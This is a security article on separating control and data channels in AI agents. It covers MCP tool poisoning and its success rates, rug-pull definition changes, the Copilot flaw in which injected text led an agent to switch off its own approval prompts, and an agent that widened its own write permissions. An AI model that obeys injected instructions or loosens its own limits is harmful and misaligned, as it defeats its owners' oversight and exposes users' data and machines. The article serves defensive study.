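# Security of administrative and control channels in AI agent systems

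## Trust zones, control channels and data channels

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as reading a mailbox, searching the web, changing a file or running a program. The data plane consists of the parts and channels that carry the agent's work, including the user's requests, the documents the agent reads, the results its tools return and the replies the model writes. The control plane consists of the parts that set, store and distribute the rules for what the agent may do. An administrative channel is any path through which a person or program changes an agent's configuration, permissions, tools or keys.

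Security depends on preventing the content an agent processes from changing the rules that govern the agent. Anyone can send the agent an email, but an email should not be able to change which mailboxes the agent may open. Ashang (2026) writes in *Zero Trust in the Cloud* that, for cloud systems in general, access to the control plane means access to the whole environment. An intruder with that access can change policies and turn off logging, and the activity often looks like ordinary administration.

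### The parts of an agent system

Most agents have some version of the nine parts below, though a single program may serve as several of them. The harness is the program that runs the model. It assembles the text the model reads and passes the model's requests to the tools.

| Part | What it does | Data channels | Control channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads text, writes replies and requests tool calls | Conversation, documents, tool results | Standing instructions and tool descriptions, in the same text |
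| Harness | Runs the model and applies permission rules | Everything going to and from the model | Permission rules and tool lists |
| Tools | Search, send mail, edit files, run commands | Requests and results | Settings for which tools exist and what they can reach |
| Sandbox | Confines the programs the agent runs | Files and program output | Limits on file and network access |
| Gateway | Passes on model calls, tool calls or user messages | The calls and messages | Routes, spending limits, keys |
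| Policy store | Holds the permission rules | None | Rules, and changes to them |
| Key store | Holds passwords and access keys | None | Keys, and rights to use them |
| Approval prompt | Asks a person to allow or refuse an action | The description of the action | The person's answer |
| Logs | Record what happened | The entries | Settings for what to record and who may delete it |

A user's message counts as data even though it directs the agent, because it does so within the rules without changing them. The approval prompt involves both data and control, since the question usually contains text the model wrote and the answer is a control message. Tool descriptions can come from outside the organisation, for instance through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agents use to discover and call outside tools.

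### From telephone tones to routers

The distinction between control and data planes comes from telephone engineering. To handle a long-distance call, exchanges had to send each other its destination and signal when it began and ended. For most of the twentieth century, they did this over the same circuit that carried the conversation. The Bell System Technical Journal's *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (1978) describes the two methods that dominated long-distance lines. One method used a single tone whose presence or absence showed the state of the call. The other used pairs of tones, drawn from a set of six, to represent the digits of the telephone number.

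Callers could also make the tones that controlled the phone network. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes the best-known case, from the 1960s, when playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone gave free calls and a plastic whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but the general weakness remained because commands and conversation shared a channel. Engineers call control messages in-band when they share a channel with the data, and out-of-band when they have their own.

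Bell eventually moved the signals out of the voice circuits. In May 1976 a new system linked a long-distance exchange in Madison, Wisconsin, with one in Chicago, and carried the signalling over separate data links between the exchanges' processors. Fraud was one reason for the change, but Bell's engineers also complained that tones were slow (a call over several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect), could express few signals, and required costly equipment at both ends of every voice channel. Bell had tried a separate signalling circuit for New York–Philadelphia lines in 1922, but the approach became worthwhile across the network only with computer-controlled exchanges. One drawback of separation was that a signal no longer proved that the voice circuit worked, as a tone sent over that circuit had done.

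Computer networks later went through a similar change. In a router, the control plane determines how to handle traffic and the data plane forwards it. According to *The Road to SDN*, by Feamster, Rexford and Zegura, conventional routers tied the two tightly together, which made configuration faults hard to debug and routing hard to predict. Researchers and network operators began to separate them in the early 2000s. This led to software-defined networking (SDN), in which one control program manages many forwarding devices.

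Earlier research on active networking explored nearly the opposite approach. In its "capsule" model, data packets carried code for machines along the route to run. Active networking never spread widely, and sceptics could dismiss it as inherently unsafe, partly because they mistakenly believed that end users would write the code. An email that a language model may treat as an instruction is similar to a capsule.

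Even in modern networks, the separation is often logical rather than physical. In *SDN*, a reference on the field's terms, Haleplidis et al. (2015) note that control-plane entities usually exchange protocol messages in-band, and the forwarding plane then redirects them to the control plane for processing. They also distinguish the management plane, which configures and maintains devices, from the control plane, which decides what happens to packets. Below, "control plane" covers both when applied to agents, and "policy administration" means changing the rules themselves rather than deciding a single request under them.

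Vendors use "control plane" in another sense. In IBM's *What is an agent control plane?*, it means a system that deploys, operates, monitors and governs all of an organisation's agents. IBM includes routing requests to the right agent, which is data-plane work in the older sense. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a draft from an industry body, is closer to the sense used here. It treats the control plane as all the control surfaces across the system through which an owner keeps authority over an agent, rather than as a single product or layer. A fleet-management product may hold much of an agent's control plane, but a settings file on a programmer's laptop is also part of it.

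### Checking every action

A security rule has no effect unless some component applies it to each action. The classic account of such a component, called a reference monitor, came out of US Air Force security planning in 1972. Whenever a running program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks whether the program's user has permission. An implementation must be tamper-proof, handle every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test. The operating systems of the time met none of these conditions because they were huge and ran with full privileges. A flaw almost anywhere in them could give a user control of the machine. The planners also expected permissions to change often, and they intended to put the programs for changing them inside the same protected core as the checks.

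Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), drew eight design principles from experience with such systems. Levchenko's university course on computer security, *CSE 127* (2017), still presented them from the original journal pages. Four of the principles matter most for agents.

- Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also makes remembered answers suspect, because a saved "yes" has to change whenever the permission behind it does.
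- Least privilege means that each program and each user works with only the privileges the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error.
- Fail-safe defaults mean refusing access unless a rule permits it. The argument turns on what people notice. A faulty mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to refuse too much, and somebody soon complains. A faulty mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow too much, and in normal use nobody sees it.
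- Separation of privilege means requiring two keys where one would do. If different people, programs or organisations hold them, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

A control that stops working altogether fails closed if the system then refuses actions, and fails open if the system allows them.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference for how to divide the work of an access check. "Zero trust" means that nobody gets access merely for being inside the network. A policy decision point decides whether to allow an action, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision by opening, monitoring and closing the connection. NIST splits the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which sends the resulting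 commands to the enforcement points and issues any credentials for the session.

The name "policy administrator" can be confusing, because that component executes decisions and does not write the rules. Policy administration is the earlier step, in which the rules come in through a management interface or the policy engine generates them. A source that serves many enforcement points may send them a policy bundle, which is a versioned package of rules and data.

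NIST also wants the components that make and enforce decisions to communicate on a logically separate network that ordinary devices cannot reach directly. The enforcement point, however, must send and receive on both planes. It is the only place where they must meet, so a designer worried about leaks between them should probably check it first.

### Drawing the zones

A trust zone is a group of components that the operator trusts equally, with a checked boundary separating them from everything else. NIST compares it to an airport boarding area, where the airport treats all passengers, crew and staff as trusted once they have passed the security checkpoint. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to what happens beyond it, so NIST recommends making the area behind each check as small as possible.

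In *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends defining three tiers of trust zone (public, internal operational and privileged) and documenting which paths between them are legitimate. Network rules then determine which machines can reach one another, and identity rules list which callers may invoke each agent. The identity rules are needed because network rules cannot verify who is calling, so without them any agent that could reach another's address could give it instructions. At the tools, a policy engine blocks calls that break the zone rules, even if the agent can reach the tool through a gateway. AWS also recommends an alarm on any configuration change that would open an unauthorised path between zones.

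AWS warns against a flat network, in which every agent has a direct path to every other and a problem in one can spread to all. It considers guarding only the public-facing agents nearly as bad, since everything behind them then forms one large zone of implicit trust. Within that zone, an agent can give orders to agents with more authority.

AWS draws its boundaries between agents. The same method works inside a single agent, although the middle tier then needs dividing.

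### An assistant that reads email and edits code

Consider an assistant that reads a programmer's email and edits the code that the programmer maintains. Its components fit into four zones:

- Outside: the people who send email, and the web. This is AWS's public tier.
- Workspace: the model, and the sandbox with a working copy of the code.
- Checkpoint: the harness with its chat window, the mail tool and the gateway.
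- Administration: the policy store, the key store, the approval prompt and the logs. This is the privileged tier.

The model shares a zone with the sandbox, even though it may well run in a provider's data centre, because both handle text that strangers wrote, and trust depends more on exposure to such text than on location. The workspace and the checkpoint both belong to AWS's internal operational tier, but they need a boundary between them because the harness applies rules to the model's requests, and programs that the model starts should not be able to alter the harness.

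Suppose a customer emails a bug report, and the programmer asks the assistant to fix the bug and write back. This task involves the following boundary crossings.

| Crossing | What passes | Plane |
|---|---|---|
| Outside to checkpoint | The mail tool fetches the customer's email | Data |
| Checkpoint to workspace | The harness gives the model the email and the programmer's request | Data |
| Checkpoint to workspace | The harness puts standing instructions and tool descriptions into the same text | Control, in-band |
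| Workspace to checkpoint | The model requests a change to a file | Data |
| Administration to checkpoint | The policy store supplies the rule on file changes | Control |
| Checkpoint to workspace | The harness makes the change in the sandbox and returns the result | Data |
| Workspace to checkpoint | The model requests that a reply go to the customer | Data |
| Checkpoint to administration | The approval prompt receives the draft reply | Data |
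| Administration to checkpoint | The programmer's approval comes back | Control |
| Administration to checkpoint | The key store releases the mail password to the mail tool | Control |
| Checkpoint to outside | The mail tool sends the reply | Data |
| Checkpoint to administration | The harness writes log entries | Data |

In this exchange, the programmer acts as a user when typing requests into the chat window and as an administrator when answering the approval prompt. The two channels need to stay separate even though the same person uses both.

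No control message in the table starts in the outside zone or the workspace, as a designer would want. Data does travel into administration, however. The draft reply and the log entries may both contain text from the customer's email, so the person who reads them there may be reading text from an untrusted zone.

### Where agents strain the model

The row marked in-band is the weak one in the table. A model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text. Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The Record gives the example of an applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruitment system to approve it. The system may act on that sentence instead of reading it as part of the document.

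Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers prompt injection worse than SQL injection, the older problem it resembles. In SQL injection, an attacker slips database commands into something like a web form. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying "there is only ever 'next token'", and complete mitigation may never be possible. Researchers are working on ways to detect injected text, train models to give real instructions priority, and mark for the model which parts are data. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* objects that all of these impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. These methods, which are the same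 type of remedy as AT&T's changes to its tones, may well make attacks rarer.

The telephone company's eventual fix, moving commands out of the voice channel, only partly works for agents. Bell could do this because nobody needed to direct an exchange by talking. An agent's permission rules, tool lists and keys can also move out-of-band, but the content of its task cannot, because the agent has to act on what it reads. The customer's email, for instance, is useful because it describes what to fix.

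NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. In the example, the customer has no right to open the programmer's mailbox or touch the code, but the assistant can do both. If confusion is always possible, security depends on how much authority the model has and where that authority is limited. A well-written email might lead the model to ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions, but a rule at the enforcement point would still hold.

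The separation between control and data channels also weakens when an agent can edit its own controls. Agents often have tools that can write to their own control plane. A coding assistant, for example, needs to change files, and its permission rules may also be stored in a file, perhaps in the same folder as the code. An agent that runs commands may also be able to reach its gateway's administrative interface. If it obtains the master key, the single credential that gives full administrative rights over the gateway, the gateway may be unable to distinguish the agent's calls from the owner's.

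If an agent can write to its harness's settings file, the reference monitor is no longer tamperproof, and no alarm signals the failure. The harness may treat the write as an ordinary data edit, but the file's contents become control when the harness next starts and reads them. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation covers start-up and maintenance, so it would require a check at that point too. Some newer designs run the policy check in a separate process or require a signature on each permission, which keeps the authority to grant permissions out of reach of the agent's own tools.

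The more common response is to stack controls, placing a permission rule, a sandbox, an approval prompt and a log between a misled model and any harm. As with Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys, the stack protects better than one control only if no single event can defeat every control in it.

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several controls at once. NIST mentions an ordinary arrangement in which one component issues certificates to devices and another issues them to users, but both depend on the same root authority. This arrangement is vulnerable to a common-cause failure because anyone who stole the root key could forge either kind of certificate.

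## Prompts and tool definitions that travel with the data

An agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions can appear in the same text that the model reads as a stranger's email. The standing instructions come from the agent's owner, but a tool's description usually comes from whoever runs the tool, as in MCP. This means that part of the text controlling the agent is written by a party that the owner wants to control.

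### How an agent learns about its tools

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of the harness that talks to it. Local servers run on the user's own machine, and remote ones answer over the internet. Model Context Protocol (2026) released the current version of the standard on 28 July 2026. Under that version, which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes, an agent finds and uses a tool roughly as follows:

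1. A person adds the server to the agent's settings file, which is a control channel in its own right.
2. The client can ask the server which versions and features of the protocol it supports. Earlier versions began with a compulsory handshake, which the July version dropped, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).
3. The client requests the list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which specifies the inputs the tool accepts. It also states how long the client may reuse the list before asking again.
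4. The harness puts the names, descriptions and schemas into the text that the model reads.
5. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. The client sends the call to the server, and the harness adds the result to the model's text.
6. When its tools change, the server should notify any client that has subscribed to such notices. The notice gives no details, so the client has to fetch the list again.

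Tool descriptions begin to influence the model's behavior at the fourth step, because the model relies on them to decide when and how to use each tool. Under the Model Context Protocol standard, server authors are expected to take advantage of this. The standard gives the example of a shopping service that mentions in a description that baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity. But the model reads all the descriptions together, and nothing limits a description's influence to the tool it describes, so text from a weather service can affect how the model uses the mail tool.

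Security researchers call it tool poisoning when a server hides instructions to the model in its tool definitions. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) measured how often this works in eleven frameworks (the software libraries from which developers build harnesses), with OpenAI's plain programming interface as a baseline. They used 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, in which the user asked for something harmless while a malicious server tried to obtain a planted secret. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 tests that produced a verdict. The researchers confirmed that the secret reached their listening server in only 12.1% of those successes, but this figure understates the danger because in about half of the successes the agent had called a dummy tool that sent nothing onward.

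The frameworks provided almost no defence. Nine of the twelve set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no code in any framework that checked descriptions. Two did better by accident. Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to register two tools with the same name, and AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. A pattern-matching scanner caught 20 of the 45 scenarios but also rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions. Harmful descriptions are hard to detect because useful ones also contain instructions for the model. The researchers sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all five.

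### The protocol's own protections

MCP's most detailed security rules concern access to the servers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one program to act for them at another service without giving it their password. A protected server rejects the client's first request and directs the client to an authorization server. The user logs in there and approves the client's access. The authorization server then issues an access token, which the client must present with every later request.

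When the client asks for a token, it must name the MCP server it intends to use. That server must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for it, so a thief who steals a token for a calendar server cannot use it at a payroll server. This protection depends on support from the authorization server, but clients must send the name either way.

An MCP server may also need to call another service, such as a company's file store. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing on the client's token, so it has to obtain a separate one. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a passed-on token can bypass any limits and monitoring that the other service bases on whom a token was issued for. The service's logs may also attribute requests to the wrong party. Worse, the service may trust a request because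 it appears to come from the MCP server, which makes the service a confused deputy.

Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service under a single identity. A user's consent for one client could then cover another that the user never approved, so these servers must record consent for each client separately.

Tokens carry scopes, which define what the holder may do. The guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting more when an operation needs them. But a client that receives no hint about which scopes it needs will ask for every scope the server advertises, so least privilege then depends on the server advertising few scopes.

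Authorization is optional in MCP, and local servers are supposed to take their credentials from the machine they run on instead. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote servers in which about 41% had no authentication.

The protocol gives less protection against what a server sends to the model. A server can annotate a tool, for instance to declare that it only reads data. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls all annotations hints, so each client decides how much weight to give them, but clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. The *Tools* page does not extend this warning to tool descriptions, which come from the same server. It does recommend showing users which tools the model can see and asking them to confirm operations.

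### Definitions that change after approval

A user who approves a tool has seen, at best, the description it had that day, so Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered answers applies to that approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that gain trust and later change their descriptions or code, an attack it calls a "rug pull". According to the catalogue, MCP has no integrity check on tool definitions, and current clients do not alert users when one changes. The protocol's change notice offers little protection against a malicious server, because the server itself has to send it.

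One remedy is pinning, in which the client stores a hash of the tool's definition, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, when the user approves the tool. Each time the client fetches the tool list, it checks the stored hash against a new one. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that builds such checks, describes a proposal to make every MCP server publish these hashes. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026, and the July version's list of changes includes neither pinning nor signing of tool definitions.

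*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) outlines a scheme called ETDI that goes further by having the provider sign each tool's definition with a private key and give it a version number that cannot change. The agent's host program verifies the signature before loading the tool. Any functional change needs a new signature and approval. A registry keeps the public keys, the signed definitions and a log of changes.

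Pinning raises the same alert when a maintainer rewords three tool descriptions as when an attacker replaces them, as trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* points out from a practitioner's perspective. Somebody has to read the changes, and people who see mostly harmless ones may well stop reading them.

Signing has a more basic limit, because a signature proves who published something but not what it does. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed document-scanning tool that worked but also leaked data. They ran it under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files and network addresses a tool may use. MCPGuard blocked transfers to an unlisted address in every trial with its network controls active, but in all seven configurations it missed data sent inside requests to a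 permitted address. Aun and colleagues describe this as a limit of the approach rather than a bug, since MCPGuard controls where a tool may send data but does not track which data it sends.

| Measure | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Which clients may call a server | What the server tells the model |
| Tokens for one server only | Use of a stolen token elsewhere | Misuse at that server, and data the model itself carries between servers |
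| Ban on passing tokens on | Confusion about who is calling a further service | Whether the server obeys, which the client cannot see |
| Pinning | Changes to a definition after approval | A definition that was harmful from the start, and changes to the code behind it |
| Signing | Who published a definition or program | What the publisher put in it |

### CaMeL: planning before reading

None of these measures stops the model from following instructions in text that it should only read. The CaMeL design (Debenedetti et al., 2025) assumes that a model may do this and keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan.

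*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises a design with three parts. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter, an ordinary program, carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send the budget to the auditor whose address is in Monday's meeting notes.

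1. The privileged model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the auditor's address, opens the budget and emails it to that address.
2. The interpreter opens the notes and labels the text with its source.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address, which the interpreter labels as coming from the notes.
4. The interpreter opens the budget and labels it with the people allowed to read it.
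5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels on the address and the budget against the policy. It sends the email only if the policy allows this combination.

An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a step, because the plan already exists. It can still change a value, for instance by getting the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The policy can use the labels to catch this, but refusing every address from the notes would block the task the user asked for, and accepting every one would let a planted address through. A better rule would check whether the recipient is allowed to read the budget, though someone has to write that rule and keep the list of readers up to date.

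Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants hostile instructions in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks. These results are for 2025 models, but some of the gap in task completion comes from the design itself. A planner that cannot see the notes cannot handle a request such as "do whatever the notes ask", because the steps depend on what the notes contain.

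CaMeL also has a weak point, because its planner needs information about the available tools. If that information comes from MCP descriptions, a poisoned description reaches the only model that the design treats as trusted.

### What later work added and disputed

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) considers how companies might deploy the design. It argues that CaMeL adds protection beyond a sandbox, because a sandbox that permits email cannot detect whether a message contains stolen data, while CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from. CaMeL's weakness is that its plans are written in a restricted form of Python. Features inherited from Python, such as the way errors redirect a program, make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simpler rules.

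A more serious objection is that CaMeL can mislabel a tool's reply. According to Aun and colleagues, it bases the label mainly on the tool's identity and the inputs to the current call, which assumes that nothing else affects the reply. A tool that stores data from earlier calls breaks this assumption, and in one of their tests CaMeL labelled such a tool's reply as public.

Their alternative, germline execution, restricts the data that the tool's code can access. For each call, the system makes fresh copies of the tool from a clean process that has never held user data. Each copy receives only the data that its destination is allowed to receive, and the system discards the copy afterwards. Hidden code can still run, but it can leak only data that the recipient could already access. Aun and colleagues detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, while the baseline defences and a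 reduced version of their own system leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. The guarantee assumes that the copies are isolated, and it covers only disclosure, so a tool could still send a harmful command to a service it is allowed to use.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies a looser form of CaMeL's idea to coding agents. CaMeL fixes the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted, whereas the paper's system, CapScope, fixes only the permissions. Given the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, a model predicts which files and commands the job will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed set of permissions, which the harness stores outside the model's text. The agent can then plan freely within those permissions. When it hands part of the job to a second agent, it passes on only the permissions that part requires,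 so an agent that runs the tests need not have permission to edit the code.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five repair tasks, planting instructions in five kinds of place, such as source files and program output. The injected action went ahead in 3 of 75 runs under CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 under three simpler schemes. CapScope completed 68 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 for the others, so the protection had little effect on the number of repairs completed.

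The sample is small, and CapScope has clear gaps. An injected instruction can still misuse a permission that the agent legitimately holds. A permitted test command runs whatever code the project contains, so Bouras and colleagues still want it sandboxed. And because a model predicts the permissions, they can be too broad from the start.

### Fixed boundaries and trained models

CaMeL and CapScope both leave the final decision on an action to ordinary code. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that every secure agent has to do this. They require a system to classify text as a command or as data by the channel it arrived on, regardless of what the text says. A language model cannot meet this requirement, since even the markers that separate the owner's instructions from the user's are part of the text it reads, and an attacker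 can imitate them. The model must therefore learn to tell commands from data by their content, which the attacker controls. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that some hostile text will always have a non-zero chance of passing as an instruction. A second model that reads the same text as a guard has the same weakness.

Their proposed design, Trinity, has three parts:

- Action governance: the model can only propose actions from a fixed list. A checker that contains no language model allows or denies each proposal, and trusted code carries out the approved ones.
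- Information-flow control: every document, memory entry and tool result carries a label such as untrusted, internal or confidential. Confidential material cannot move to a less trusted place unless someone declassifies it in a separate, logged step.
- Privilege separation: a planner reads untrusted material but cannot use privileged tools. A worker can use them, but it sees only labelled summaries and extracted fields.

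Trinity's planner reads untrusted text, which the planning model in CaMeL never does. If Trinity handled the request about the budget, an instruction in the meeting notes could change the whole plan, and the checker would have to stop any harmful actions that resulted. This design lets the agent adapt to what it reads, but it relies more heavily on the policy. One of Bhattarai and Vu's sample rules requires an agent whose latest input was untrusted to get the user's confirmation before reading confidential material. An assistant that works in a mailbox all day would trigger that rule constantly.

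Bhattarai and Vu concede that writing good policies is hard and consider this the most serious objection to their position. They reply that a checker only has to enforce rules people have written, which is easier than judging whether an arbitrary action is safe. Their case rests on argument, and they give targets for Trinity's performance: no forbidden actions on injection benchmarks, under 5% of legitimate actions blocked, and less than a 10% fall in completed tasks.

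The main alternative is to train models to rank instructions by source. Such a model gives the owner's instructions priority over the user's, and treats text in documents and tool results as information rather than instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli's tests support this approach, because nearly all the intended resistance came from the models. Attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% against Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. The rates for three newer Claude models were 1.9% (Sonnet 5), 1.5% (Opus 4.8) and 0.4% (Fable 5), compared with 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro.

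Newer or larger models are not automatically safer. Mistral Large 3 did worse than both its predecessor and a much smaller Mistral model. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is differences in the developers' alignment work, though their tests cannot isolate the effect of training a model to rank instructions. Recognising an attack does not guarantee that a model will resist it either. In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then followed the instructions in it.

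An attack success rate of 0.4% is low enough to make a practical difference, and the claim that training cannot help much looks outdated. However, the tests used 45 fixed scenarios and did not include prompts automatically optimised against the model. Real attackers can adapt and try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about a third of the time. Bouras and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks on coding editors succeeded up to 84% of the time, which suggests that the success rate depends heavily on the model and the attacker.

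Bhattarai and Vu's theorem is also inconclusive, because a non-zero chance could be one in two or one in a trillion. People rely on cryptographic keys, which also have a non-zero chance of being guessed, because they can calculate how small that chance is. Nobody can yet calculate the chance that an attacker who chooses the text will get past a trained model. Where one successful attack would expose a password or send out a confidential file, that uncertainty is a good reason to enforce the rule in code, however well the model scores.

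Models still need training to resist manipulation, because fixed rules can allow harmful actions. A rule can stop the budget from going to a stranger, but it cannot verify that an email is truthful. If a line in the meeting notes persuades the agent to misstate a figure in an email to the right auditor, the email would pass checks on its recipient and labels, and only the model's own resistance could prevent the error.

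## Coding agents that can edit their own settings

Enforcing a rule in code helps only while the agent cannot rewrite the rule, and a coding agent may be able to rewrite it with its file-editing tool. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could use this weakness in GitHub Copilot to take over a programmer's computer.

### The GitHub Copilot flaw

GitHub Copilot is an AI programming assistant available in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. In agent mode, Copilot can edit files, run commands and call outside tools, and VS Code asks the user to confirm the riskier actions. In mid-2025, however, the agent could create and change files in the open project without approval, including the settings file that controlled whether VS Code asked for confirmation at all.

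Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a disclosure by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how an agent that followed instructions planted in a source file, a web page or a tool's reply could turn off its own approval prompts and then run an attacker's commands on the programmer's machine. A single edit to its settings removed the confirmation step for commands, web browsing and other tools, so this was a common-cause failure as well as a prompt injection.

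VS Code showed users the agent's edits and let them keep or undo each one. But according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, the edits were already on disk by then, and choosing "keep" did nothing. Reviewing an edit afterwards is often good enough for source code, which usually has no effect until someone runs it. It is too late for a settings file that the editor reloads after every change, because the new settings apply before the user has read them.

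Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and at least two other researchers had also found it. Microsoft released a fix in August under the number CVE-2025-53773, the flaw's identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), a Spanish copy of the catalogue entry, gives a severity of 7.8 out of 10. It lists only Visual Studio 2022, a separate Microsoft program, as affected, so a company that relied on the list alone might not have known to update VS Code.

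GitHub describes two broader repairs. The first stops VS Code's agent from editing files outside the workspace, which is the set of folders the user has open. This protects the user's personal settings, which GitHub's author had changed in a similar attack. Project settings lie inside the workspace, so the second repair makes agent mode ask for confirmation before it edits certain sensitive files. Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) lists this change among the release's security features, and GitHub (2025) announced it on 12 September.

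### Gaps in the repair

The new guard was incomplete. On 11 November 2025, Microsoft published two advisories, both titled *Sensitive file editing guard bypass*, on ways a misled agent could edit sensitive files without the usual check. In the first, rated high in severity, the guard covered the creation of new files less strictly than changes to existing ones. In the second, rated moderate, the guard did not properly validate the file paths that the agent passed to its editing tools. Version 0.32.5 of the Copilot Chat extension fixed both flaws.

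Microsoft (2025) knew of no attacks using the path flaw and considered them unlikely. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), published the same day, disclosed a third way to bypass the same protections. VS Code 1.105.0 includes a fix for it.

These are ordinary programming mistakes, but the guard's design makes them likely. It allows the agent to edit everything in the workspace except the files on a list, the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. For the guard to work, its designers have to think of every file that can act as a settings file, every operation that can change one and every way of writing its name.

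Roo Code (2025), the maker of another coding agent, fixed a similar flaw in July 2025 that let an agent change the editor's settings if the user had allowed it to write files without asking. Two months later, Roo Code had to protect a second kind of configuration file that was missing from its original list of protected files. Rehberger also points out that developers often run several agents in one project folder, where one agent could rewrite another's settings. To prevent this, each product's list would have to include its competitors' files.

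Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes an agent that asks before editing configuration files and important project files. Users can tighten or loosen this list in their settings, so an agent that could edit those settings could choose which files it has to ask about.

### An experiment with ordinary requests

To exploit the Copilot flaw, an attacker had to mislead the agent. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) studied how often agents loosen their own limits during ordinary work. They used their own software, Dispach, which runs agents and stores each agent's configuration in one file. By default, every agent has a tool that changes settings in that file without asking the user.

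The study grew out of an incident in which a user asked an agent to create a file, but the agent had no permission to write in the user's home directory. The agent widened its own permissions by adding the home directory to its list of writable locations, then created the file.

Hossain and Mahmud divide an agent's settings into three classes of field:

- Capability fields determine what the agent can do, such as which tools it has, when it runs and which model it uses.
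- Scope fields determine where the agent may act and who can reach it. They include the folders it may write to, the people who may message it, the network address it listens on and the way callers prove their identity.
- Gate fields control the enforcement mechanism, for example the list of forbidden commands and the check on writes after the agent has read untrusted material.

Under their rule, an agent may change capability fields but never scope or gate fields. A check inside the settings tool, which they call a containment floor, blocks forbidden writes before they reach the file. In the version they tested, the floor protected six fields. For five of them, it blocked any new value, even a stricter one, because the tool cannot always determine whether a change narrows or widens a limit. For the sixth, it blocked only the value that would turn the gate off.

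The tool also rejects any field that is not on its list of permitted fields, so if a developer adds a new setting and forgets about security, the agent cannot change it. This is a fail-safe default, unlike VS Code's list of protected files.

The floor applies even when the agent's owner asks for the change, because the settings tool cannot distinguish the owner's messages from a stranger's. If an agent could change who may message it, a message it was reading might persuade it to do so. Owners who want wider limits have to edit the file themselves, which is less convenient but gives them an out-of-band administrative channel.

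#### How the test worked

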